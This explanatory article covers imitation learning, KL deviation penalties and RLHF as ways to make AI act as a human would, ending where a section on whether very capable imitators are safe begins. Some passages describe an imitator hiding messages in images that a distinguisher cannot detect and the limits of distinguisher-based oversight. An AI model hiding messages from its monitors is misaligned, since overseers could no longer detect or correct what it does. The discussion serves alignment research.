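# Training AI to act as a human would: prediction, deviation penalties and simulation

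## Three ways to use a human as the standard

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Few people could write down everything they want from an assistant as a rule or a score, and a system that pursues an incomplete score can score highly without doing what they want. But people act on their intentions every day, and their actions leave a record. A natural proposal is therefore to use a person's behaviour as the standard and build a system that acts as that person would.

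An AI system can use a human as the standard in three ways. It can predict what the person would do and do that. It can pursue some other goal but incur a penalty for departing from what the person would do. Or it can simulate the person's thinking and act on the conclusion. People confuse these designs because all three might behave alike in ordinary situations, but they need different things from the human and fail in different ways.

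### One invoice assistant, built three ways

Suppose a firm wants software to do the job of a clerk who pays its suppliers. She checks each invoice against the order, then pays it, holds it or phones the supplier. One morning an invoice for £4,800 arrives from a supplier the firm has used for years, but with a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or somebody may be attempting a familiar kind of fraud. In this situation, the clerk nearly always phones the supplier.

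Its engineers could train a model on several years of her records, pairing what she saw with what she did. Given the new invoice, the model assigns a probability of 90% to phoning, 9% to holding and 1% to paying at once, and the software chooses its action at random with those probabilities. Nothing in the model's training refers to the firm's money. If the clerk tends to pay a friend's invoices early, the software will too.

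The engineers could instead write a score, with a point for each invoice cleared and a bonus for each early-payment discount, and train the software by trial and error to raise it. With only this score, the software would pay every invoice at once, whether or not the account was new, because that scores best. So the engineers subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the software's conduct and the clerk's. A large penalty produces software that acts much like the clerk and improves little on plain prediction. If the penalty is small, the score largely determines what the software does. The firm hopes that a penalty somewhere in between will produce an assistant that does the clerk's job better than she does, without doing anything she would find alarming.

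The last design simulates how the clerk makes up her mind. The simulated clerk reads the account number, compares it with the one on file, recalls a fraud from last spring, weighs the nuisance to the supplier and decides to telephone. The software then acts on her decision. The firm can give the simulated clerk an hour for a decision that gets a minute in the office, or run ten copies of her and compare their answers, neither of which is possible with only a record of her acts. How much of the real clerk the model has to contain is a matter of degree. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a related but more modest idea, training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning steps. To work out how many pineapples there are in Denmark, such a model would first answer smaller questions about the population, the number of pineapples an average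 Dane eats in a year and how long a pineapple keeps, and then combine the answers as the expert would.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Leike and colleagues define it over the whole history of actions and observations, so the clerk's memory of last spring counts as part of her situation. Her actual behaviour is the *trusted policy*, a term from *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). Cohen and colleagues note that the trust need only cover the particular bad outcomes one wants to avoid. The clerk may be slow and curt with suppliers, but the firm trusts her not to empty its account.

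A *predictor*, or imitator, is a system trained to output the action the human would take; it approximates the trusted policy. The *base policy* is the policy that the penalty measures deviation from. Engineers use a predictor of the clerk as the base policy because computing the penalty requires the exact probability of every action on every possible invoice, and nobody can get those probabilities from the clerk herself. Cohen and colleagues' paper centers on the gap between a predictor and the human it imitates.

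### What the human supplies

The clerk can teach the software by doing the job, by judging its work or by stopping it.

When the clerk does the job herself, she provides *demonstrations*. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines these as a reference of optimal behaviour for the agent to imitate. The definition assumes that her work is optimal by her own standards, which may not be true when she is tired. Demonstrations also do not respond to anything the agent has done. The clerk's records cover only the situations she got herself into, so if the software makes a mistake that she never makes, they contain no example of how to recover from it.

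*Judgements* work the other way round: the software acts, and the clerk rates the result or picks the better of two. The classification in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns on this point. A comparison evaluates behaviour that the person has observed, whereas for a demonstration the person has to imagine the behaviour and produce it. Since no clerk can judge millions of attempts, engineers train a *reward model* on a sample of her verdicts and let it score the rest. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

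P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores one way of handling an invoice two points above another, it predicts that the clerk will prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit her recorded choices. So the reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts her judgements rather than her actions. The two can differ, because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that there are exceptions, such as tasks where the whole output is a yes or a no. Checking that answer may be as hard as working it out, unless the system must also explain it.

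*Interventions* happen while the software runs. The clerk watches it and either blocks a payment or lets it through and marks it afterwards as wrong. The engineers learn that one act in one situation was bad, but not which of the remaining acts she would have chosen. A correction gives them more information because she also supplies the improved version. If she does nothing, she may have approved of the payment, or she may not have been watching. Unless the engineers use a block as a penalty in training, the software may well try the same payment again.

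Leike and colleagues discuss two algorithms that use a closely related arrangement, TAMER and COACH, which learn from a person's feedback on single actions. A user could teach an agent to do a backflip this way without being able to do one. However, the user has to foresee where each action leads, because the agent takes into account only the feedback on its next step.

A predictor needs only demonstrations. An agent with a deviation penalty can learn its reward from judgements, its base policy from demonstrations, and some extra penalties from interventions. Simulation is the most demanding, because records of what the clerk did reveal little about how she came to do it. Leike and colleagues point out that this is a problem for imitation generally, since a person may solve a problem by seeing an analogy with a quite different one, and a learner that sees only the actions will struggle to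 predict or reproduce that step.

### How a language model combines prediction and optimisation

Developers have used these designs most in language models, usually by combining them. A language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

Engineers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The human standard at this stage is whoever wrote the text. The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting model as having a great deal of knowledge but hardly any ability to use it on command. Engineers then use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model still learns by prediction, but only from good responses to example instructions. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) equates this with behaviour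 cloning, a classical form of imitation learning, in which training raises the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated response.

One reason to go beyond demonstrations, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that many of the things people want from a response, such as tact or harmlessness, have no single correct version for a model to copy. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers collect comparisons between the model's own outputs, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they usually include a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The aim is now optimisation rather than imitation, which makes the language model an agent of the invoice-scoring kind, with a predictor as its base policy. Developers usually repeat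 the process, revising the comparisons and the reward model and training again.

When a program can check the work, such as a sum or code with tests, that program can replace the reward model. *What Broke & Why* reports that training for such tasks often uses no human preferences. The book adds that reinforcement learning depends on the earlier stages, because it can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes.

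The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of one such process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Most of that time went to prediction, since pretraining and its extensions, on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

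In the later stages, Olmo often learned to predict text that people had not written. The fine-tuning set has over two million examples, and other language models wrote most of the reasoning in them. The next stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Instead of asking people to judge the pairs, the team took the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, presuming that the strong model's would be better. Reinforcement learning then ran on about 100,000 prompts, with programs or another language model scoring the responses. People wrote many of the prompts and most of the original text, but very little of the later feedback came from people reviewing Olmo's output.

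The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, describes pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens, then training separate specialists through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For tasks that no program could check, the team replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which graded answers against written rubrics, with few human annotations. Finally, the team merged more than ten specialists by training one model to match their output distributions. Training thus returned to imitation at the end, this time of models that had already been optimised. "Prediction first, optimisation second" is a fair summary of the standard recipe, but developers don't always follow that order.

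### Measuring the gap between two policies

Both training a predictor and penalising an agent require a measure of how far one policy lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

summed over every action x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit. The divergence is zero only when P and Q agree. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) can differ enormously. The reason is that the formula takes its average over P's behaviour. An action that P never takes contributes nothing, whatever probability Q gives it. If P sometimes takes an action that Q rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite.

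In the earlier example of the invoice with the new account number, suppose there are only two options, to pay at once or to do anything else. Suppose also that the predictor pays at once 1% of the time, while the real clerk does so more and more rarely.

| Clerk pays at once | KL(clerk‖model), nats | KL(model‖clerk), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 |
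| 1 in a trillion | 0.010 | 0.220 |
| never | 0.010 | infinite |

The middle column hardly moves. The right-hand column grows without limit, although the model is the same in every row.

Training on demonstrations reduces only the quantity in the middle column, because the clerk generates the examples. Any probability the model puts on paying at once raises its loss slightly, because it leaves less for what she did. No example marks paying at once as something she would not do. Suppose she never pays at once, and the records hold 100 such invoices. A perfect model would give her record a probability of 1, and the model with the 1% error gives it about 0.37. A hundred invoices are therefore rather weak evidence against the second model, even though it will eventually wire money to a stranger.

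Cohen and colleagues begin their formal results with the case in the bottom row. Suppose the base policy takes some action with a tiny probability, the human never takes it, and an agent copies the base policy exactly. The agent has zero divergence from the base policy, and the human is also very close to the base policy, yet KL(agent‖human) is infinite. An agent can therefore be close to a good model of a person without being close to the person. An infinite divergence need not mean a disaster. It would also result if the software occasionally used a greeting that the clerk never uses, because KL divergence measures how improbable a departure is, not how harmful.

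Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF is a kind of imitation, which would make prediction and optimisation harder to separate. In their derivation, training the reward model fits a distribution to the responses people chose, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards that distribution. Fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which spreads probability over everything in the data. The reinforcement step minimises divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to its target, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. The result holds under conditions that include the Bradley–Terry model and a fixed weight on the penalty. Even under those conditions, RLHF imitates machine outputs that people preferred to other machine outputs. The invoice assistant would learn to make payments like those the clerk had approved, though she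 might have made none of them herself.

### Where the comparison comes from

Much of this way of dividing the subject comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a series of posts in 2015 and 2016 on the merits of mimicry and maximisation. *Against mimicry*, preserved on the explanatory site Arbital, describes an imitating agent he called the "copycat". It appealed on safety grounds because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but Christiano concluded that a machine unable to match human performance exactly would give no such guarantee. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximisation, for instance by having the system maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, looks for a compromise built around a model that learns to tell the system's work from the human's.

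He also thought his colleagues underestimated how common imitation was. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators; reinforcement learning was the main exception. He did not expect imitation methods to become dangerous as they grew, but he worried that "they may simply stop working" and that something else would then replace or supplement them.

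Leike and colleagues, writing two years later mostly from DeepMind, centred their programme on reward modelling and listed imitation among the alternatives. They accepted that a system that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should also be aligned, but they saw four problems: expert demonstrations are costly, the reasoning behind human actions is hidden, good behaviour is hard to maintain in new situations, and even a perfect imitator does only as well as the person it copies. They thought imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term but might be useful as a "stepping stone".

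*Olmo 3* suggests that assessment was about right, though it slightly undervalued imitation, which still takes up most of the training time. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on the reasoning of a strong outside model made their fine-tuned model worse, which they took as a sign that learning from imitation was close to saturation. Preference training and reinforcement learning still helped. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.6 on a set of 2025 competition mathematics problems after fine-tuning, 62.7 after preference training and 64.6 after reinforcement learning. On a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 and then rose to 88.2 over the same stages. These figures come from one laboratory, and the model was imitating another model rather than a human.

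## Predicting what the human would do

Christiano's copycat relies purely on prediction, doing whatever it predicts its user would do in its place. On Arbital, he wrote that the idea is more sensible than it first appears, and he answered several objections to it but could not answer another.

### Putting a person in the machine's place

When the AI is a payments program, it is not obvious what it means for a person to be "in its place". Christiano proposed having the user operate the AI by remote control. She still pursues her own interests, but her actions must take the same format as the AI's outputs. For instance, the invoice clerk might work for a few months through the software's own screen, with one button to pay, one to hold and one to phone. What she would do in the software's situation is then whichever button she presses.

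She will still know things that the software doesn't. For example, she may have overheard that a supplier was changing banks. Christiano thought this difficulty would resolve itself, because the model learns to predict her from whatever it can observe. The model does learn this, but suppose she pays one in ten of the invoices that look like this one, always because of something she has overheard. Without that information, the best possible predictor will pay one in ten of them at random, so its record will look just like hers even though it often pays the wrong ones.

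A person may also be bad at the job. Robot controllers already make movements that nobody could manage with a joystick, and a system that copied a clumsy operator would be clumsy too. Christiano proposed copying a person who has AI help. One system handles the basic motions, the person combines them to do a complex task, and a second system learns to imitate the person and the first system together. He argued in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that imitation therefore need not stop at human level, but he called it an open question whether the method could use all of an AI's abilities. The help weakens the safety argument somewhat, because if the helper is itself an imperfect copy, the next system learns its mistakes too.

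Christiano argued that a predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods internally. For example, running a route planner may help it predict which route a driver will take. So a copycat can do a lot of search and planning, provided that it uses them to get the prediction right. Christiano was replying to another objection, that predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve the problems that the person is solving.

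An AI that imitates its user should not try to take over the world unless its user would, but this holds only as far as its predictions of the user are accurate. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues against the claim that even very advanced imitators could cause human extinction, but much less advanced imitators can still fail in less drastic ways.

### Two ways to score an imitation

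Engineers usually measure how well the model imitates a person by the log probability it gave to what the person actually did. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's real answer. If the clerk phoned and the model had given phoning 90%, the loss is 0.1 nats. If she paid at once and the model had given that 1%, the loss is 4.6 nats.

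The alternative uses a second model, the *distinguisher*, which guesses whether a human or the imitator produced an answer. The imitator is rewarded for fooling the distinguisher. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares the two signals and finds that each is weak where the other is strong.

Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive, and the imitator can't. A distinguisher that checks the rows, columns and boxes will catch the imitator every time, so the engineers can see at once that the imitation is bad. They couldn't see this from log loss alone, because nobody knows in advance how low a good loss would be. An average loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gives a probability of about 5% to the person's actual answer, which would be astonishingly good for the wording of an email but poor for a puzzle with a single solution.

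Log loss also requires more of the model, which has to assign a probability to an answer as well as produce one. Suppose a person picks two large primes, multiplies them and writes down only the product. A program can imitate her perfectly by doing the same. But to assign a high probability to the number she wrote and a low one to its neighbours, the program would have to recognise which numbers are products of two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The Arbital post makes the general point that behaviour that is easy to copy may not be easy to assign probabilities to.

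The distinguisher can only penalise differences it can detect. Suppose people always send photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator sends photographs of cat drawings with a message hidden in the pixels. If the distinguisher can't find the message, training doesn't discourage the imitator from including it, though the set-up gives it no incentive to do so. The same is true of any other difference that matters to people but that the distinguisher can't detect.

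According to Arbital, log loss avoids the problem of hidden messages, because the model is scored on photographs that people really took, and any probability it assigns to doctored ones leaves less for the real ones. Log loss does penalize hidden messages, but the penalty can be very small. A model that hid a message in 1% of its photographs would lose only 0.01 nats per example. A penalty of that size was too weak to teach the clerk's predictor never to pay a stranger.

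### When the best imitation is the worst behaviour

Both signals work best when the imitator can match the person. Christiano could not answer the objection that the imitator usually can't do this in any rich domain. A machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and unable to do others at all.

His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human stacks them successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also reliably make the pile collapse just as the human does.

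Let s be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks slowly, so that it fails with probability 1 − s. The human never stacks slowly, so

KL(robot‖human) = s · ln(s / 0) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s) / 0.05)

For any s above zero, the first term is infinite. If s is zero, the first term vanishes and the second is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. So the robot that minimises the divergence knocks the pile over every time.

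Other measures of similarity rank the three robots in the table the same way. The third column is the chance that the robot and the human do the same thing on a given trial. The fourth is the average probability an ideal distinguisher would assign to a robot's attempt being human, if it were shown equal numbers of human and robot attempts.

| Robot's behaviour | KL(robot‖human), nats | Matches the human | Taken for human | Blocks stacked |
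|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | infinite | 0.25% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Log loss does not solve the problem. It corresponds to the divergence in the other direction, KL(human‖robot), which is infinite for all three robots because none of them can stack in three seconds. Engineers could avoid the infinity by giving every outcome a tiny minimum probability. The robot's loss on the 95% of demonstrations that show a quick success would then be the same whatever it did, so it could improve its score only on the failures. Stacking slowly 95% of the time scores 0.15 nats per trial worse than always failing.

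A pure predictor avoids this problem while it only makes predictions, since it can predict a three-second success without being able to perform one. But once someone connects it to the arm, it will send commands for a quick stack that the arm cannot follow, and the pile will presumably fall anyway.

As with the greeting that the clerk never uses, these measures ignore whether a departure from the human's behavior does any harm. Stacking the blocks slowly and throwing one through the window both have probability zero. The engineers could leave time out of the comparison, and a robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time would then count as a perfect copy. But someone would have to decide that speed is irrelevant and that, say, the force of the grip is not. That means describing part of what the human wants, which imitation was meant to avoid. Christiano saw no easy and principled way around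 this.

Real robots' abilities rarely divide so neatly in two, but failure is often easier for robots and other AI systems to copy than success. For example, a language model that cannot prove a theorem may still perfectly imitate a student giving up.

### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the other Arbital post, proposes that if the machine cannot do a task the way the human does, the human can try to do it the way the machine would. Christiano had also been considering a design in which the system predicts which actions the user would approve of. He thought this design suited weak systems, which could not fool the user, while imitation suited powerful systems, which could copy her. But real systems would probably be strong in some respects and weak in others, so they might learn to manipulate the user before they could imitate her.

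The scheme has three players: Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, a second AI system that acts as the distinguisher. A round goes as follows.

1. Hugh carries out the task. He must always succeed at it, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.
2. Arthur produces its own attempt. It has no information about the purpose of the task and aims only to pass for Hugh.
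3. Eva looks at the attempts and guesses which player made which.
4. All three adjust and play again, until one of them is stuck.

In the block-stacking example, Eva soon learns to identify Hugh when the blocks are stacked in three seconds and Arthur when the pile collapses, since Hugh no longer fails. Hugh therefore slows down to ten seconds. Arthur can now pass for him, but only by stacking the blocks, so it ends up stacking them slowly and successfully, which no earlier human demonstration had shown.

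In the ordinary distinguisher game, the human does not adjust to the classifier, as Hugh does in Christiano's scheme. Christiano compared his scheme with apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. In their method, a classifier learns to separate the expert from every strategy the learner has tried so far, and the learner then looks for a strategy that the classifier classifies as the expert's. (If the classifier were trained only against the latest strategy, the two could repeat the same cycle.) Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner could do as well as the expert on any score of the relevant kind. Arbital gives an example of what may happen when that assumption fails. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier learns to label any player who collects a star as human, and the learner wastes time trying to get stars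 when it could have matched the human's score by other means. In Christiano's version, the human inspects the classifier's rule and stops collecting stars, so the classifier has to find some other difference.

Arthur can learn whatever lies in what Christiano calls the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which may be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Christiano defines the intersection relative to Eva. A task lies outside it if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into a human-looking set and an Arthur-looking set, such that Hugh cannot learn to succeed by any means in Arthur's set and Arthur cannot learn to succeed by any means in Hugh's. If Eva can find no such division, Arthur can learn the task.

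The scheme is therefore useful only for tasks that both Hugh and Arthur can do. To handle harder tasks, Hugh would need AI assistants of his own, and Christiano said he was less certain how often such bootstrapping would work here than in the approval-based design. Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know which of his habits identify him as the human. Trial and error may be enough to learn this about how fast he moves his hand, but for an explanatory document he might need Eva to explain its guesses. Eva and Arthur also have to stay roughly matched in ability, as experience with adversarial training had already shown.

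Running the game for every decision would take more work than having Hugh make the decisions himself, so Christiano proposed running it only occasionally. Arthur proposes an action, and the system usually takes it. Sometimes the system pauses instead, and Hugh studies the situation and chooses an action without having seen Arthur's proposal. Eva then guesses which action is Hugh's and which is Arthur's. Eva gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, and Arthur receives the opposite score. Because Arthur cannot predict which decisions will lead to a game, it has reason to choose every action as if a game might follow.

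Christiano was reassured that neither machine is trying to bring about anything in the world. Only Hugh is trying to achieve the task, and if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, a catastrophic action will reveal that Arthur took it, not Hugh. But this reassurance covers only what Eva can detect. Eva would miss the hidden message in the cat drawing as easily as any other distinguisher would, and Hugh cannot see the message either, so he has no reason to imitate it.

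### Small errors over a long task

Stacking blocks can count as a single act, but most work consists of many acts, and each one affects the situation in which the next takes place. Suppose an imitator driving a car has a 1% chance at every step of doing something the human driver would not do. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A single slip matters mainly because it can lead to more. The driver's records, like the clerk's, show no recoveries, so once the imitator is on the verge it may well make another mistake. In the worst case it never recovers. The expected number of wrong steps is then about 0.5 in a task of ten steps and 37 in a task of 100, so a task ten times as long has about seventy times as many errors.

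Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the task has T steps, and the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, then

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

With 100 steps and a 1% error, the extra term is 100, which is the most any driver could lose, so the bound is uninformative. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They give a formula for one in which the model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. At 1% error, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

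Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training examples from the situations the learner encounters. The engineers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They then let that policy drive and record the situations it reaches, though the expert may make some of the decisions in early rounds. The expert labels each recorded situation with what she would have done there. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include situations where the car is on the verge, labelled with how the expert would steer back to the road. Ross and colleagues reported that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

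The guarantee improves from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most extra cost that one wrong act can cause if the expert takes over immediately. On a wide, empty road, the expert might need only three steps to recover, so the bound on extra cost for 100 steps at 1% error would be 3 instead of 100. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert as it learns.

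DAgger also has the practical drawback that the half-trained policy must be allowed to make mistakes. This is fine in a racing game, but the clerk would be labelling situations in which the software had already paid the wrong people. Some other imitation methods query the human before the policy acts if its uncertainty is high.

### The case for plain prediction

For over a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to expect trouble from simple prediction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for long tasks can vanish if the engineers train with log loss. Their result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation is

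expected shortfall ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the most that a whole task can be worth, N is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear. For a task worth at most 1, with a million candidate policies and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 0.1, however many steps the task takes.

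The proof is about whole runs rather than single steps. Until the first departure, the imitator and the expert are in the same situations. The chance that the imitator departs at some point on its own run therefore equals the chance that it would disagree at some point on one of the expert's runs, which training can control directly. Whatever happens after a departure, the imitator can lose at most R. Log loss suits this argument because the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole run.

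The 63% figure still holds for any imitator with an independent 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. Under the theorem's conditions, though, an imitator with enough demonstrations would not make errors like that.

The conditions are demanding. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly. The total value of the task must not grow with its length; if every step is worth something, R grows and the number of demonstrations needed rises in proportion to the number of steps. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. People are also inconsistent, and when the expert's choices vary at random, the learner has to estimate their frequencies, which takes much more data. If every step is also worth something, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

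Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task. The imitator's shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in small experiments with language generation, although those results were less clear. The experts in the two control tasks were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which behave much more consistently than a clerk would.

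They also proved that, under these conditions, questioning the expert during training brings no general improvement over using log loss on recorded demonstrations. This matters to anyone deciding whether to use DAgger, but they thought that questioning an expert probably does help in practice and that the standard assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

Two results from 2025 show what happens when the assumptions fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert exactly, which must be true to some degree of any language model trained on the whole internet. It measures how far a model's complete outputs differ from the expert's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. In some cases, the best available model has an error of ε², but minimizing log loss selects one whose error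 is around ε² times the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, on a task of a thousand steps, a learner might end up with an error near 1 when 0.001 was possible. In other cases, log loss fails altogether even though a good model exists. This is a more general form of the block-stacking problem, in that training may not select the most useful model available when none can copy the expert perfectly.

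Cleverer training methods would help less than one might hope. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that sums a loss over individual steps cannot avoid this kind of growth, including methods that query the expert. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that, even for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can extract that information well enough to remove most of the growth.

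Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The software can exactly match the clerk's choice between paying and phoning, but it will never match a steering angle to the last decimal place, so it will always deviate somewhat. They proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error grew by 10% at each step, for example, a deviation of one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

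This can happen even when the system is naturally stable, like a ball in a bowl, and the expert is stable too. Recordings of the expert may fit two accounts of how the system responds, and the right reaction under one account destabilises the system under the other. The learner could avoid this risk by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, doing nothing produced larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

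The proof covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more elaborate policies did better, including ones that commit to a sequence of four or eight actions at a time. This *chunking* is already common in robotics. It may help by reducing the number of decisions, an explanation that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) set out to test using a variant of DAgger. A task of 100 steps takes only 13 decisions in chunks of eight. If each decision still had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would fall from 63% to 12%. However, the robot doesn't react to anything new while it works through a chunk, which makes chunking a poor choice near pedestrians.

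*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the stiffness of the controller that turns a robot's predictions into movement affects the spread of its errors, so the same predictor may be steady at one stiffness setting and erratic at another. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, but that when a system fails, engineers should look first at the coverage of the data and at how deployment differs from training before they blame prediction itself. It also notes that learners using recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparisons could not.

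### Copying the brake light

An imitator can also predict the expert very well by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns to drive from a view of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

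Training could miss this. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 video frames, and the light comes on one frame after she starts. A model that brakes only when the light is on matches her on 49 of the 50 frames, missing only the one in which she saw the pedestrian. When the model drives by itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

The clerk's records could cause the same problem. If her screen shows a "call in progress" flag whenever she picks up the phone, a predictor that acts every few seconds may learn to phone when it sees the flag. This rule would match the old records very well, even though the flag appears only after she has decided to call.

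In several games and control tasks, De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input. This worsened performance in every one, even though the imitators predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. In the video game Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted the expert better than the one without it, but played worse.

They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used the game Grand Theft Auto V. One model was given the car's recent path and the other was not. The model with the path had the better prediction score on held-out data, 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better. But it drove only about half as far, 145 against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision difference is less certain because the counts varied widely. Choosing between the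 two models by prediction score would therefore have selected the worse driver.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then ran experiments to find which subset to use. Fourteen inputs have 16,384 possible subsets, so they estimated the value of each input separately instead of trying every combination. In one version of the experiment, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. On two simple control tasks, this beat DAgger with far fewer questions; DAgger needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. In the second version, they let the policies act and compared the total reward each one earned, which took only tens of trials.

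The version that used rewards gave better final results, and it was the only one that worked on the Atari games. This is a problem for imitation, because the engineers hoped to do without a reward. They must rely on the weaker version unless they have a reliable measure of good driving, in which case they can train on that measure directly.

Later researchers have looked for less demanding fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common case, where the imitator learns to repeat the previous action. For example, a car might stay stopped because it was stopped a moment ago. The paper calls this the "copycat problem", which is unrelated to Christiano's copycat. Its method needs no trials in the real environment, but the engineers have to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue. *GABRIL* (2025) also uses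 a record of where the demonstrator was looking, and trains the network to attend to the same places. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, for example, the network is trained to attend to the pedestrian, where the driver is looking, rather than to the dashboard.

The problem remains when people give judgements instead of demonstrations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learner inferred a reward from people's preferences between pairs of attempts and still picked up the wrong causes, even with large numbers of comparisons.

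## Would a very good predictor of humans be safe?

Most of the failures described so far come from imitating badly, as when the robot cannot stack blocks as fast as the person or the car brakes in response to the wrong cue. A much better imitator would make fewer such mistakes, but it might also be far more capable, and several writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently capable imitator could be dangerous for other reasons. In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that such a system would very likely not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments that it would.

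### The argument and its premises

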